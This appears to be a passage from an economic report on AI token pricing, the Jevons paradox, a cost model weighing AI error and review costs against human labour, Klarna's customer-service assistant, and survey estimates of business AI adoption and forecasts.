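Individual subscriptions cost much less than the same usage at token prices. Willison pays Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each and uses about $1,000 worth of tokens from each. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) gives a more extreme example: a $200 ChatGPT subscription covers use that could cost as much as $14,000 at OpenAI's token prices. These comparisons overstate the subsidy because they use list prices rather than the provider's costs. If OpenAI cut its token prices by 75%, the $14,000 would become $3,500, but OpenAI would still spend the same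 amount serving the subscriber.

Large firms have mostly lost this discount already. Willison notes that such plans are no longer available to companies of Uber's size, and Pylon, a smaller company, has outgrown them. An end to cheap subscriptions would hurt individuals and small businesses but barely affect large firms that pay by the token. By October, the average price in Silicon Data's index had fallen to less than half its May peak, although Landymore had suggested in June that tokens might never be cheaper than they were then, because providers were subsidising them to attract customers.

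Competition is the strongest reason to expect low prices to last, because customers can leave. Woolf points out that programmers can switch models by changing one setting. Many can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April, it charged $0.14 per million tokens of input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cached input. At those prices, the 50-turn session would cost about two cents to read. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, it published a chart of quality against cost, which shows that Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model at the old price.

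It is less clear how many businesses switch. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens used on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November. But Ramp found in August that only 3.6% of businesses paid for the platforms through which firms usually reach open models, and those platforms offer closed models too. Kharazian's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, written before the summer's price cuts, gives the small number of firms switching as one reason American developers had not yet lowered prices broadly. They did so within weeks, either because the threat of customers switching was enough or because they were mainly competing with each other. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's average price had fallen 38% since 1 August, to $0.48 per million tokens, and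 that Chinese developers were fighting a price war of their own.

Open-weight models also limit how far prices can rise. If OpenAI and Anthropic both doubled their prices, a firm that uses AI to process invoices could switch to an open-weight model that was good enough for the task, either running it on rented GPUs or paying one of the many companies that do. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of companies have already copied. This protects firms with routine work better than firms that need the very best model, which may have only two or three suppliers.

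### The Jevons argument

Many investors expect falling prices to increase total spending. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after the steam engine became more efficient, because people found many new uses for it. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, told Fortune that AI is another case of this "Jevons paradox", since companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents. On this view, AI developers can afford to cut prices because the extra volume will more than offset the cuts.

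Whether falling token prices raise total spending depends on how strongly demand responds. OpenRouter calculates a measure of price elasticity. A value of 1 means that token use grows just enough to keep total spending unchanged when prices fall, and a higher value means that spending rises. EconoTimes reports values of 5.5 for the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 for the third and 1.2 for the fourth up to 16 November. Over the whole period from early January, paid token use grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, while the average price fell by 83%.

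OpenRouter's customers increased their use by 39% in four weeks, while growth in their spending fell to about zero. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reads these data as the end of the Jevons effect and says that elasticity is getting closer to zero. That goes too far, because at zero elasticity price cuts would not lead to any extra use. The data also leave out subscriptions and purchases made directly from developers, which make up a large part of the market.

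The measure also treats growth that would have happened anyway as a result of price cuts. Models improved during the year and agents' sessions got longer, and both raise token use at any price. A temporary discount gives cleaner evidence. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* covers 27 July to 14 August, when OpenAI's Terra and Luna models were discounted but Sol stayed at its list price. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol. Customers clearly care about price, but most of the market share that the two models gained came from other companies' models, so much of the jump was existing work moving to a cheaper supplier.

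Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, finds evidence on both sides. Token use in a panel of Ramp's customers grew 11.1-fold while spending grew only 4.7-fold, but Anthropic's share-offering documents show much faster growth in its sales. The answer may also differ by customer. According to CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), OpenRouter found that large companies tend to keep the savings from lower prices, while growing companies that build their products around AI use more AI.

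This dispute matters most to people who have invested in AI companies. Phillips cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the largest US cloud companies will make capital investments of $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, and revenue has to grow quickly to justify that. For a business that uses AI, flat spending and rising use mean it is getting more for its money. How much more is uncertain, because an agent that takes 100 turns instead of 50 to complete a task reads four times as many tokens. A 39% increase in tokens may therefore be a much smaller increase in work completed.

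Disappointed investors could demand higher prices for business customers. After the cuts of 2026, prices could rise a lot before returning to their earlier levels. If Anthropic doubled Opus 5.5's prices, reading the 50-turn session would cost $1.78, about five cents more than it did with Opus 5 in July. Sol's prices would have to rise almost fourfold for the same session to cost what it did in June.

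## When is AI cheaper than a person once checking and errors are counted?

AI is usually cheaper than a person if its mistakes do little harm or a reviewer catches nearly all of them. If one missed mistake can cost thousands of dollars, AI may cost more than a person even when the model costs a dollar to run. The price of inference determines which is cheaper only when it approaches the cost of the labour that AI replaces.

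### The comparison

The expected cost of giving a task to AI is

$$\text{AI cost} = I + R + e\,c\,D + e\,(1-c)\,L$$

Here *I* is the cost of inference, *R* is the cost of human review and *e* is the AI's error rate. The reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, each of which costs *D* to redo. Each error that the reviewer misses causes a loss of *L*. If a person does the task instead, the expected cost is

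$$\text{human cost} = W + h\,L$$

where *W* is the wage cost and *h* is the person's error rate.

Suppose a person does a task in 50 minutes at $36 an hour, which costs $30 in wages, and gets it wrong 2% of the time. If AI does the task instead, inference costs $1 and a ten-minute review costs $6. The AI gets 10% of tasks wrong, and the reviewer catches 70% of those errors. A person then redoes each task with a caught error for $30.

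The AI then costs $1 + $6 + $2.10 = $9.10 per task, plus 3% of the loss from a missed error. The person costs $30 plus 2% of that loss. Using AI saves $20.90 per task but lets through one more error in every 100 tasks, so AI is cheaper until a missed error costs $2,090. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | AI is cheaper if a missed error costs |
|---|---|
| No change | Less than $2,090 |
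| Inference costs $2 | Less than $1,990 |
| The reviewer catches 39% of errors | Less than about $530 |
| The reviewer catches 80% of errors | Any amount |
| The AI's error rate is 5% | Any amount |
| Inference costs $25 | No amount |

Doubling the price of inference hardly changes the limit, but halving the AI's error rate removes it, because only 1.5% of the AI's tasks then contain a missed error, compared with 2% of the person's. The share of errors the reviewer catches matters just as much. At the 39% shown in the table, the limit falls by about three quarters. That figure is the share of hidden defects that programmers fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

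Review is not always worth paying for. Without it, the AI in the example costs $1 plus 10% of the loss from an error, which is cheaper than the reviewed version when an error costs less than about $116. A firm that uses AI to sort its internal email could reasonably skip the review.

The $2,090 limit also slightly favors AI, because a firm with that much at stake would probably check a person's work too. With the same $6 review, the cost of using a person becomes $36.42 plus 0.6% of the loss, and the limit falls to about $1,140.

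Tepper offers a simpler rule in the McKinsey interview. An agent is worth using if its chance of success is greater than the time needed to check its work divided by the time a person would take to do the task. If a task takes a person two hours and checking the agent's work takes six minutes, the agent must succeed more than 5% of the time. The formula above gives the same result if inference is free, the reviewer catches every error and a failed attempt does no harm.

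Tepper warns that the last condition often fails. A firm can throw away a bad document, but if a customer-service agent promises a refund on a non-refundable trip, the firm has to deal with both the promise and the original request. He also argues that a more expensive model is often worth the price because its work is quicker to check. In the example, cutting review from ten minutes to two saves $4.80, so the firm could pay almost six times as much for inference and still save money, even if the more expensive model made just as many mistakes.

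### When inference is the larger cost

In the last row of the table, AI costs at least $33.10 before counting missed errors, so it is more expensive than paying a person $30 even if those errors cost nothing. An agent could run up a $25 bill in a session of about 310 turns at Opus 5.5's prices, on the same assumptions as the earlier 50-turn session. The example suggests that whether AI is cheaper depends on reliability for most short tasks but can depend on price for long agent runs.

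But a job that takes an agent 310 turns would often take a person much longer than 50 minutes. Suppose it takes a person eight hours, or $288 of labour, and the agent's work takes an hour to review. If the agent fails half the time and the reviewer still catches 70% of the failures, AI is cheaper as long as a missed error costs less than about $970. Doubling the inference bill to $50 lowers that limit to about $780, while halving the failure rate raises it to about $3,200. Reliability again matters more than the inference price, even though the run is long. The inference price decides which is cheaper when an agent needs many turns for a job that a person could do quickly.

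Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were far from that point, because their agents did the work of highly paid experts. They also kept the cost of errors low, many by releasing agents first to their own employees, since mistakes do less harm inside the company and someone is there to notice them. The one team that found inference too expensive presumably had tasks that were each worth little, since high volume alone would have multiplied the cost of labour too.

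At the other extreme, AI spending per employee can be about as high as a salary. At October's rate, the median firm among the top 1% of spenders in Kharazian's data spends $122,400 per employee a year. Tepper describes engineers who post $100,000 token bills on LinkedIn almost as a badge of honour, with no record of what their employers got in return. A bill that size could still be worth paying if the AI doubled the output of an engineer who costs $200,000. By the same arithmetic, the $300-a-day agent pays for itself if it saves more than three hours a day for a developer who costs $100 an hour, but few firms measure the hours saved.

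### What studies of whole occupations find

Economists have tried to make this comparison across the economy. In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues asked which tasks were cost-effective to automate with computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. A successor study, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), assumes that firms also choose how accurate to make their AI. A firm can leave a task to people, automate all of it, or automate part and have people do the rest.

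Partial automation is often the best choice in their model because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. The $30 task can illustrate this, again with hypothetical numbers. A firm does 10,000 such tasks a year, and each missed error costs it $1,000. The first halving of the error rate costs $20,000, and each later halving costs eight times as much as the one before.

| Error rate | Cost of the improvement | Saving per year | Time to recover the cost |
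|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | $20,000 | $160,500 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 5% to 2.5% | $160,000 | $80,250 | 2 years |
| 2.5% to 1.25% | $1,280,000 | $40,125 | 32 years |

The firm would probably stop after the first or second improvement. But if 100 such firms split the cost of the third, each would recover its share in about four months. Li and colleagues also find that a supplier selling one system to many firms can afford accuracy that no single customer would pay for.

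They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, to estimate how much labour a given accuracy saves. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, a model that is right 90% of the time removes 53% of the uncertainty, and one that is right 99% of the time removes 92%. The less uncertainty the model leaves, the less time a person needs. This estimate probably overstates the labour saved when a reviewer has to read the whole file regardless of the model's accuracy.

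The model covers 420 tasks in 263 occupations and uses a survey of 3,778 experts to establish how accurately each task must be done. For a firm acting alone, automation was worthwhile for tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for work computer vision could affect, and most of the saving came from partial automation. The share rose sharply when one system served the whole economy.

The 11% figure is a poor guide to language models, and Li and colleagues expect a considerably larger share once those are included. Most firms rent a general model already trained by its developer, which is closer to using the shared system than to building their own. Li and colleagues' claim that partial automation will often be cheapest, even in the long run, is also less secure for language models. The price of a given level of ability has been falling steeply, so accuracy that was too expensive last year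 may be affordable now.

Wages change the result too. If all wages in the $30 example were one-sixth as high, AI would be cheaper only if a missed error cost less than $265. Doubling the price of inference would lower that limit to $165, so token prices matter much more where wages are low. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rates tasks separately for each country and counts one as exposed only if current technology can take over a meaningful part of it reliably and at an acceptable cost. It also finds that conventional software, optimisation or robots can do many of the exposed tasks, so a person may not be the cheapest alternative to AI for those tasks.

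### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, began using an AI assistant for much of its customer service in early 2024. According to OpenAI, which supplied the technology, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. It did the work of 700 full-time agents, customers rated it as highly as human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profit that year.

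If the first month's volume had continued all year, $40 million would be about $1.45 per conversation. Short answers from a cheap model would cost much less than that, but a 50-turn session on Opus 5.5 would cost nearly as much, at $1.39. So even for a short task, whether AI saves money can depend on the price of the model if the labour it replaces is cheap.

A bad answer also costs fairly little. Klarna earns about $34 in revenue a year from each active customer. If every mishandled customer left for a year, the assistant could mishandle about 4 more conversations in every 100 than people do before the lost revenue exceeded the $1.45 saved per conversation. If those customers would otherwise have stayed for three years, the limit falls to about 1.4 in every 100. A wrong answer about a debt could cost more than one customer's revenue, but most questions probably don't carry that risk.

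In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had given cost too much weight and had ended up with "lower quality", Finextra reports. Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna's new scheme for freelance human agents had only two people in it, although news coverage presented this as a retreat from AI. The assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries. By November it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, Siemiatkowski said in a call covered by Customer Experience Dive (2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told the same publication that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions.

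The figures for equivalent staff are hard to check. In the first month, 2.3 million conversations equalled the work of 700 people, or about 3,300 per person. In 2025, Siemiatkowski said that 1.3 million errands a month equalled the work of about 800 people, or about 1,600 per person. Conversations and errands may be different units, and later questions may have been harder. Klarna's accounts provide a firmer test.

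Klarna's customer service and operations cost $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2025). Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports a cost of $58 million, up from $51 million a year earlier. Klarna was growing, so its AI assistant may still be saving money. The cost per active customer fell about 9% over the year to the third quarter of 2025, then rose about 5% over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Relative to the value of purchases, the cost fell 3% over the later period. If AI were still replacing a growing share of the work, costs would probably have risen more slowly. However, the figures also cover operations other than customer service, so they could hide a larger saving.

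In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's AI would continue to answer the easy questions while human help became a "VIP experience", Customer Experience Dive reported. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) says that the company hires enthusiastic customers to work part-time from home. This split between AI and people is the partial automation that Li and colleagues' model predicts.

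### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers a single task and leaves out what a firm spends to build and connect the system. In the original example, AI saves $15.90 per task if a missed error costs $500, so a firm that spends $200,000 on set-up needs about 12,600 tasks to recover the money. That would take about two and a half years for an insurer with 100 suitable claims a week, but less than two days for a bank with 10,000 tasks a day.

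Some later costs also come in large steps. Tepper says that when a firm spends about $3 million a year on one model from one provider, shortages and time-outs usually force it to reserve computing capacity. Firms that reserve capacity separately for each use can pay for two or three times what they need. Changing models can also add costs. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to keep older models running alongside newer ones.

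Liability is difficult to include because an average loss doesn't show how large the rare losses can be. If 999 of every 1,000 missed errors cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $1,100, well below the $2,090 limit. But a firm that uses AI for 10,000 tasks a month would miss 300 errors a month and could expect a million-dollar loss every three or four months, compared with one every five months if people did the work. A large company may accept the more frequent losses in return for savings of about $100,000 a month, but a single million-dollar loss could ruin a small company.

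The formula leaves out other factors that favour AI. It puts no value on customers' time, and Klarna's customers went from spending 11 minutes on a problem to less than two. It also assumes that a person would otherwise do the task, but Pan and colleagues found agents doing work that teams lacked the staff for or that took experts away from their main jobs. If nobody would otherwise do the work, AI only has to cost less than the work is worth. Checking an invoice for a possible $5 refund is not worth $30 of a person's time, but it may be worth $1 of inference if a mistaken claim does no harm.

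Finally, the formula treats each error as a separate event, but ten thousand runs of one model may all misapply the same clause of a policy, whereas ten employees will usually misunderstand the policy in different ways. Even at the same average error rate, 300 customers who wrongly lose their refunds for the same reason are more likely to attract a regulator or a joint lawsuit than 300 with unrelated complaints. Shared errors are also easier to repair than employees' unrelated mistakes, which the firm has to find one at a time. Once the firm finds one shared error, it can search for the others and correct the instruction that caused them.

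## How widely and how deeply have firms adopted AI?

Published estimates of the share of firms that use AI run from under 20% to nearly 90%, mostly because researchers count different things. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three American surveys from late 2025 for the Federal Reserve:

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
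| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), Census Bureau | Businesses | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, Atlanta Fed | Executives | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, Atlanta Fed | Executives | Workers whose firm uses any of seven kinds of AI | 78% |

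Measuring AI adoption by counting firms and by counting workers gives very different results when a few firms are much larger than the rest. Suppose an economy has 99 shops with five employees each and one company with 1,000, and only the company uses AI. Then 1% of firms use AI, but they employ 67% of workers. If 200 of the company's employees use AI themselves, 13% of all workers do. In Allen's figures for the United States, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of the workforce, and the largest firms use AI the most.

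Weighting explains only part of the gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the BTOS answers by employment, which raised the rate from 18% to 32% and closed 14 points of the 60-point gap. Even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the weighted BTOS rate was only 60% to 70%, so no weighting of the answers could produce 78%. Allen, whose note came out a month before the weighted figure, thought the gap arose mainly because the surveys sample different people and firms.

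The survey questions probably matter at least as much. The Census Bureau asks about the use of AI in general over the last two weeks. The Atlanta Fed lists specific technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, which may remind an executive of systems that nobody at the firm calls AI. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI.

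The highest adoption figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, whose 2026 survey found that nearly nine in ten organisations regularly use AI in at least one function. Of its 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The survey is weak evidence about the typical firm, which in the United States has fewer than five employees.

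### The Census Bureau's survey

Allen considers the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI. It samples about 1.2 million businesses from all employers outside farming. According to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), these are split into six panels of about 200,000, and each panel is questioned every 12 weeks for a year. Consecutive releases therefore cover different firms, so a small change between them may not reflect a real change in AI use.

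About 117,000 businesses answered the special set of AI questions that the bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026, a response rate of around 10%. A sample that large keeps random error in the national rate small, but it doesn't correct for bias if the firms that ignored the survey use AI at a different rate from those that replied. For example, if 18% of the firms that replied use AI, the true rate would be 12.6% if 12% of the others use it, and 24.3% if 25% of them do.

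The bureau has also changed the question. Until the autumn of 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the adoption rate by that measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. From 17 November 2025, the bureau asked about AI "in any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%. A government shutdown had stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, so the two series don't overlap.

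Most of that jump comes from the wording. A factory that used AI to write advertisements but not on its production line could now answer yes, and Allen's figures imply that the rate in manufacturing rose from about 5% to 12%. In professional services, where the work is largely writing and analysis, the rate rose proportionally much less, from about 23% to 33%. A chart that joins the two series would show AI use nearly doubling in two months, which almost certainly didn't happen.

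Since then the rate has risen steadily. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's page that tracks each release, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October. Averages over 12 weeks are steadier, because they cover all six panels:

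| Two-week periods ending | Average share of firms using AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 8 February to 19 April | 18.9% | 1.0 points |
| 3 May to 12 July | 20.8% | 1.9 points |
| 26 July to 4 October | 23.3% | 2.5 points |

Adoption is accelerating. Part of the latest gain could come from the new sample of firms that the bureau starts using every summer, but the rate rose only from 21.5% to 21.8% when the sample changed.

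In surveys from November to January, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. This was slightly too high, as the rate averaged about 21% from mid-May to late July. In the spring, Bonney and colleagues still expected about 22% by the autumn. The rate passed 22% in early August and was above 24% by early October, so adoption in the second half of the year was faster than firms had predicted.

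In October, after an executive order from the White House, the bureau changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026) compared the wordings in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and hoped that the new name would not confuse anyone. The first two results with the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, which shows no obvious break, though only two of the six panels had answered by then.

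Adoption counts as rapid if most firms use AI by early 2029, and it is unclear from the BTOS whether they will. The share of firms using AI has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since November 2025. At that pace, it would rise from 25% to about 43% by February 2029. At the pace of the latest 12 weeks, about 11 points a year, it would reach 50%.

### Payments instead of answers

Ramp avoids the wording problem by using payment records from more than 85,000 American businesses. It counts a firm as an adopter in any month when the firm pays for an AI product or service. By that measure, 56.8% of its customers were adopters in October 2026, up from 43.8% in September 2025, according to Kharazian.

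Ramp's customers are not typical American firms, however. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) acknowledged that businesses that choose a payment company built around AI are probably keener on AI than most. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* also shows that adoption varies with a firm's investors. In March 2026 it was 80% among firms with venture capital, 64% among those with private-equity backing and 45% among the rest.

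Even that 45% was more than twice the BTOS rate of about 19% in the same month, so investors account for only a little of the difference. Ramp's low bar for adoption may account for more. Ramp counts a firm as an adopter if one employee has a $20 subscription, which the person who fills in the Census form may not know about or think worth mentioning.

Ramp's index also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A firm whose accounting program has added an AI assistant does not count unless it also buys AI separately.

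Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* dismissed the official rates of 3% to 9% under the old question as implausibly low. The effect of the new wording suggests Ramp was right about the old question. But the BTOS rate is still less than half of Ramp's, and Ramp's data cannot show which rate is more accurate for firms that aren't its customers.

Growth in Ramp's rate slowed from about 1.3 points a month in the year ending March 2026 to about 0.9 points a month from then until October, while growth in the BTOS rate sped up. This may be because the firms most interested in AI, which are common among Ramp's customers, have mostly bought it already, and ordinary firms are now following.

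### European figures

European statistical offices report higher rates and larger increases than the Census Bureau. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37% of German firms with at least 10 employees use AI, up from 26% in 2025. In Finland the share reached 55% in spring 2026, up 17 points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Both countries were ahead of the European Union as a whole, where the official rate was 20% in 2025.

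In a survey for the European Commission, 42% of small and medium-sized companies across the EU said they used AI or algorithmic management (software that assigns or monitors work), and another 21% planned to start. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* describes the use as limited and experimental.

Germany's 37% is higher than the BTOS rate for every size of American firm below 250 employees, but the real gap is probably smaller. The American question covers only the previous two weeks, which probably lowers the US figure, since a firm that last used AI a month ago has to answer no. Changes within one country are safer to compare, and rises of 11 points in Germany and 17 in Finland within a single year are fast.

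### Which firms use AI

Larger American firms are more likely to use AI, except at the very bottom of the scale. Willison calculated these averages from the six BTOS surveys up to 4 October 2026:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |

Big companies' higher adoption rate does not necessarily mean that they use AI more intensively. As Allen notes, a firm with many employees is more likely to have someone who uses AI. If every department in the country had a 5% chance of using AI, independently of the others, 5% of firms with one department would report using it, compared with 40% of firms with ten.

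AI adoption among the smallest firms is harder to explain. Allen cites research finding that young firms, which are often small, actively use AI. An owner who works alone or with one or two others can also start using a chatbot without asking anyone.

Industry makes a larger difference than size. Allen's figures for late 2025 put the sectors in nearly the same order whether one counts firms or workers:

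| Sector | Firms that use AI (BTOS) | Workers who use generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software and publishing | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

In Ramp's September figures, adoption is again highest in information, at 80%, and lowest in accommodation and food, at 33%. But the two measures differ on health care. In the BTOS, adoption in health care and social assistance was 27.6% in early October, three points above the national rate. Among Ramp's customers, health care adoption was 42.5%, 13 points below the average. Doctors may be getting AI as a feature of their medical-records software, which Ramp would not count.

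Manufacturing shows the reverse pattern, with an adoption rate of 61% among Ramp's customers but one of the lower rates in the BTOS. The manufacturers that use Ramp are probably unusual.

### How much of the business uses AI

Most firms that use AI confine it to a small part of the business. Bonney and colleagues asked about 15 business functions and found that 57% of the firms that use AI apply it in one to three of them. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Firms were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing.

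At the start of 2026, 18% of American firms used AI, and only about 8% used it in four or more functions. Most firms that used AI therefore kept it to three or fewer functions, and by that measure adoption was gradual.

Employees' own use was also narrow. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, so in at least 5% of firms employees used AI although the firm did not report using it in any function. Most firms (65%) limited AI to three tasks or fewer. The most common tasks were writing or editing (85%), looking for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). In these tasks, the employee normally sees the output before anyone acts on it.

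Among firms that used AI, 66% used it only to assist people with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Therefore, between 6% and 8% of all American firms used AI for more than assistance. The range depends on whether the 66% refers to firms that use AI in a business function or to firms whose workers use it.

Few businesses say AI has changed their total employment. In the latest survey round Tabarrok reports, 2.0% said AI had decreased it over the previous six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it, and 95.7% reported no change. The shares were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Headcount can lag behind adoption, though, because a firm can automate some of a job long before it employs fewer people.

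*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that use AI more broadly tended to perform better commercially, and that firms using it in more functions were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. The better performance could mean that AI helps a business or that successful businesses have more money to try it. The employment finding suggests that AI's effect on jobs has been small so far partly because most firms use it in only a few functions.

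The time people spend with AI also suggests shallow use. In Allen's figures, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, 35% had used it in the previous week, and only 12% had used it every day. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms had adopted AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

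All these measures of depth date from the winter of 2025–26 or shortly before it. Since then, AI agents have become much better at long tasks, and the adoption rate has risen by about seven percentage points. Firms that started in 2026 probably still use AI in only one or two functions, which would keep the average low even if early adopters had moved well beyond that. Until the Census Bureau repeats its detailed questions, more recent evidence on depth has to come from spending and token use. The median firm in Ramp's data pays about $16 per employee a month, which suggests that most firms' use is still light.

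### Do AI agents take weekends off?

Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. If agents were doing a growing share of work on their own, businesses might use a growing share of their tokens while staff are at home. Among Ramp's customers, however, Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to Sunday's 6.5% share of ordinary card payments, and well below the 14.3% it would be if firms used the same number of tokens every day.

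A commenter on the note objected that work itself arrives on weekdays. If most customers send their messages on weekdays, an agent that answered every message without human help would still use most of its tokens on those days. Higher token use on weekdays therefore doesn't show whether people are involved in the work.

This is a good objection for customer service, but a weaker one for programming, where most AI spending goes. Software teams usually have a backlog of bugs and planned features, so an agent that could work unsupervised would have plenty to do on a Sunday. If firms don't run agents then, one likely reason is that the code isn't much use until somebody checks it.

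The fall in Sunday's share is harder to interpret than its level, because the share can fall even while businesses use more tokens on Sundays. Sunday use would have fallen only if total use had grown by less than 56% over those three quarters, and Ramp's data show growth of 37% in a single four-week period this autumn. Unsupervised use could have grown a lot while supervised use grew faster.

The mix of customers may also have changed. If supervised use followed the same weekly pattern as card payments and unsupervised use were the same every day, the 9.8% would mean that agents working alone used about 42% of all tokens in late 2025, and the 6.3% would mean that they used none by the following summer. Firms are unlikely to have given up on autonomous agents in the year when agents improved most. More plausibly, the heavy users of 2025 included many start-ups whose engineers worked on Sundays,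 and companies with ordinary office hours have since joined them.

Sunday's low share is therefore reasonable evidence that unsupervised agents do not yet account for much of what businesses buy, at least in programming, but the fall in that share is weak evidence about whether their use is growing. To measure their use directly, Ramp would need to know who started each run and who acted on the result, as the same reader suggested.

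## How does the pace compare with predictions and with earlier technologies?

People who expect rapid change made nearly all the forecasts whose dates have passed. They were mostly right about when businesses would start using AI agents, but too optimistic about how soon the agents would affect companies' results. People who expect slow change gave dates in the 2030s or no dates at all. Their forecasts cannot have failed yet, so comparing the two groups by their number of failed forecasts would be unfair to those who expect rapid change.

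### Forecasts of rapid change

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*. Pan and colleagues did find dozens of agents in regular use that year, but the predicted change in output did not reach companies in general. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. Altman wrote only that this "may" happen, so his prediction was not far wrong.

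Dario Amodei's best-known forecast runs until May 2030. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported on 28 May 2025 that he thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in "one to five years". The one-year mark has passed with no sign of unemployment on that scale. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Even among new graduates, unemployment was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, thinks AI may explain only part of that rise.

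Young workers' jobs are disappearing, but much too slowly for Amodei's forecast. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8% a year. At that rate, it would take 18 years to halve. To halve by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 17% a year from now on. This is only a rough test, because some entry-level workers are older than 25 and AI is probably not the only cause of the decline. Amodei had changed how he talked about jobs by May 2026, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), but his forecast should be judged by its original wording.

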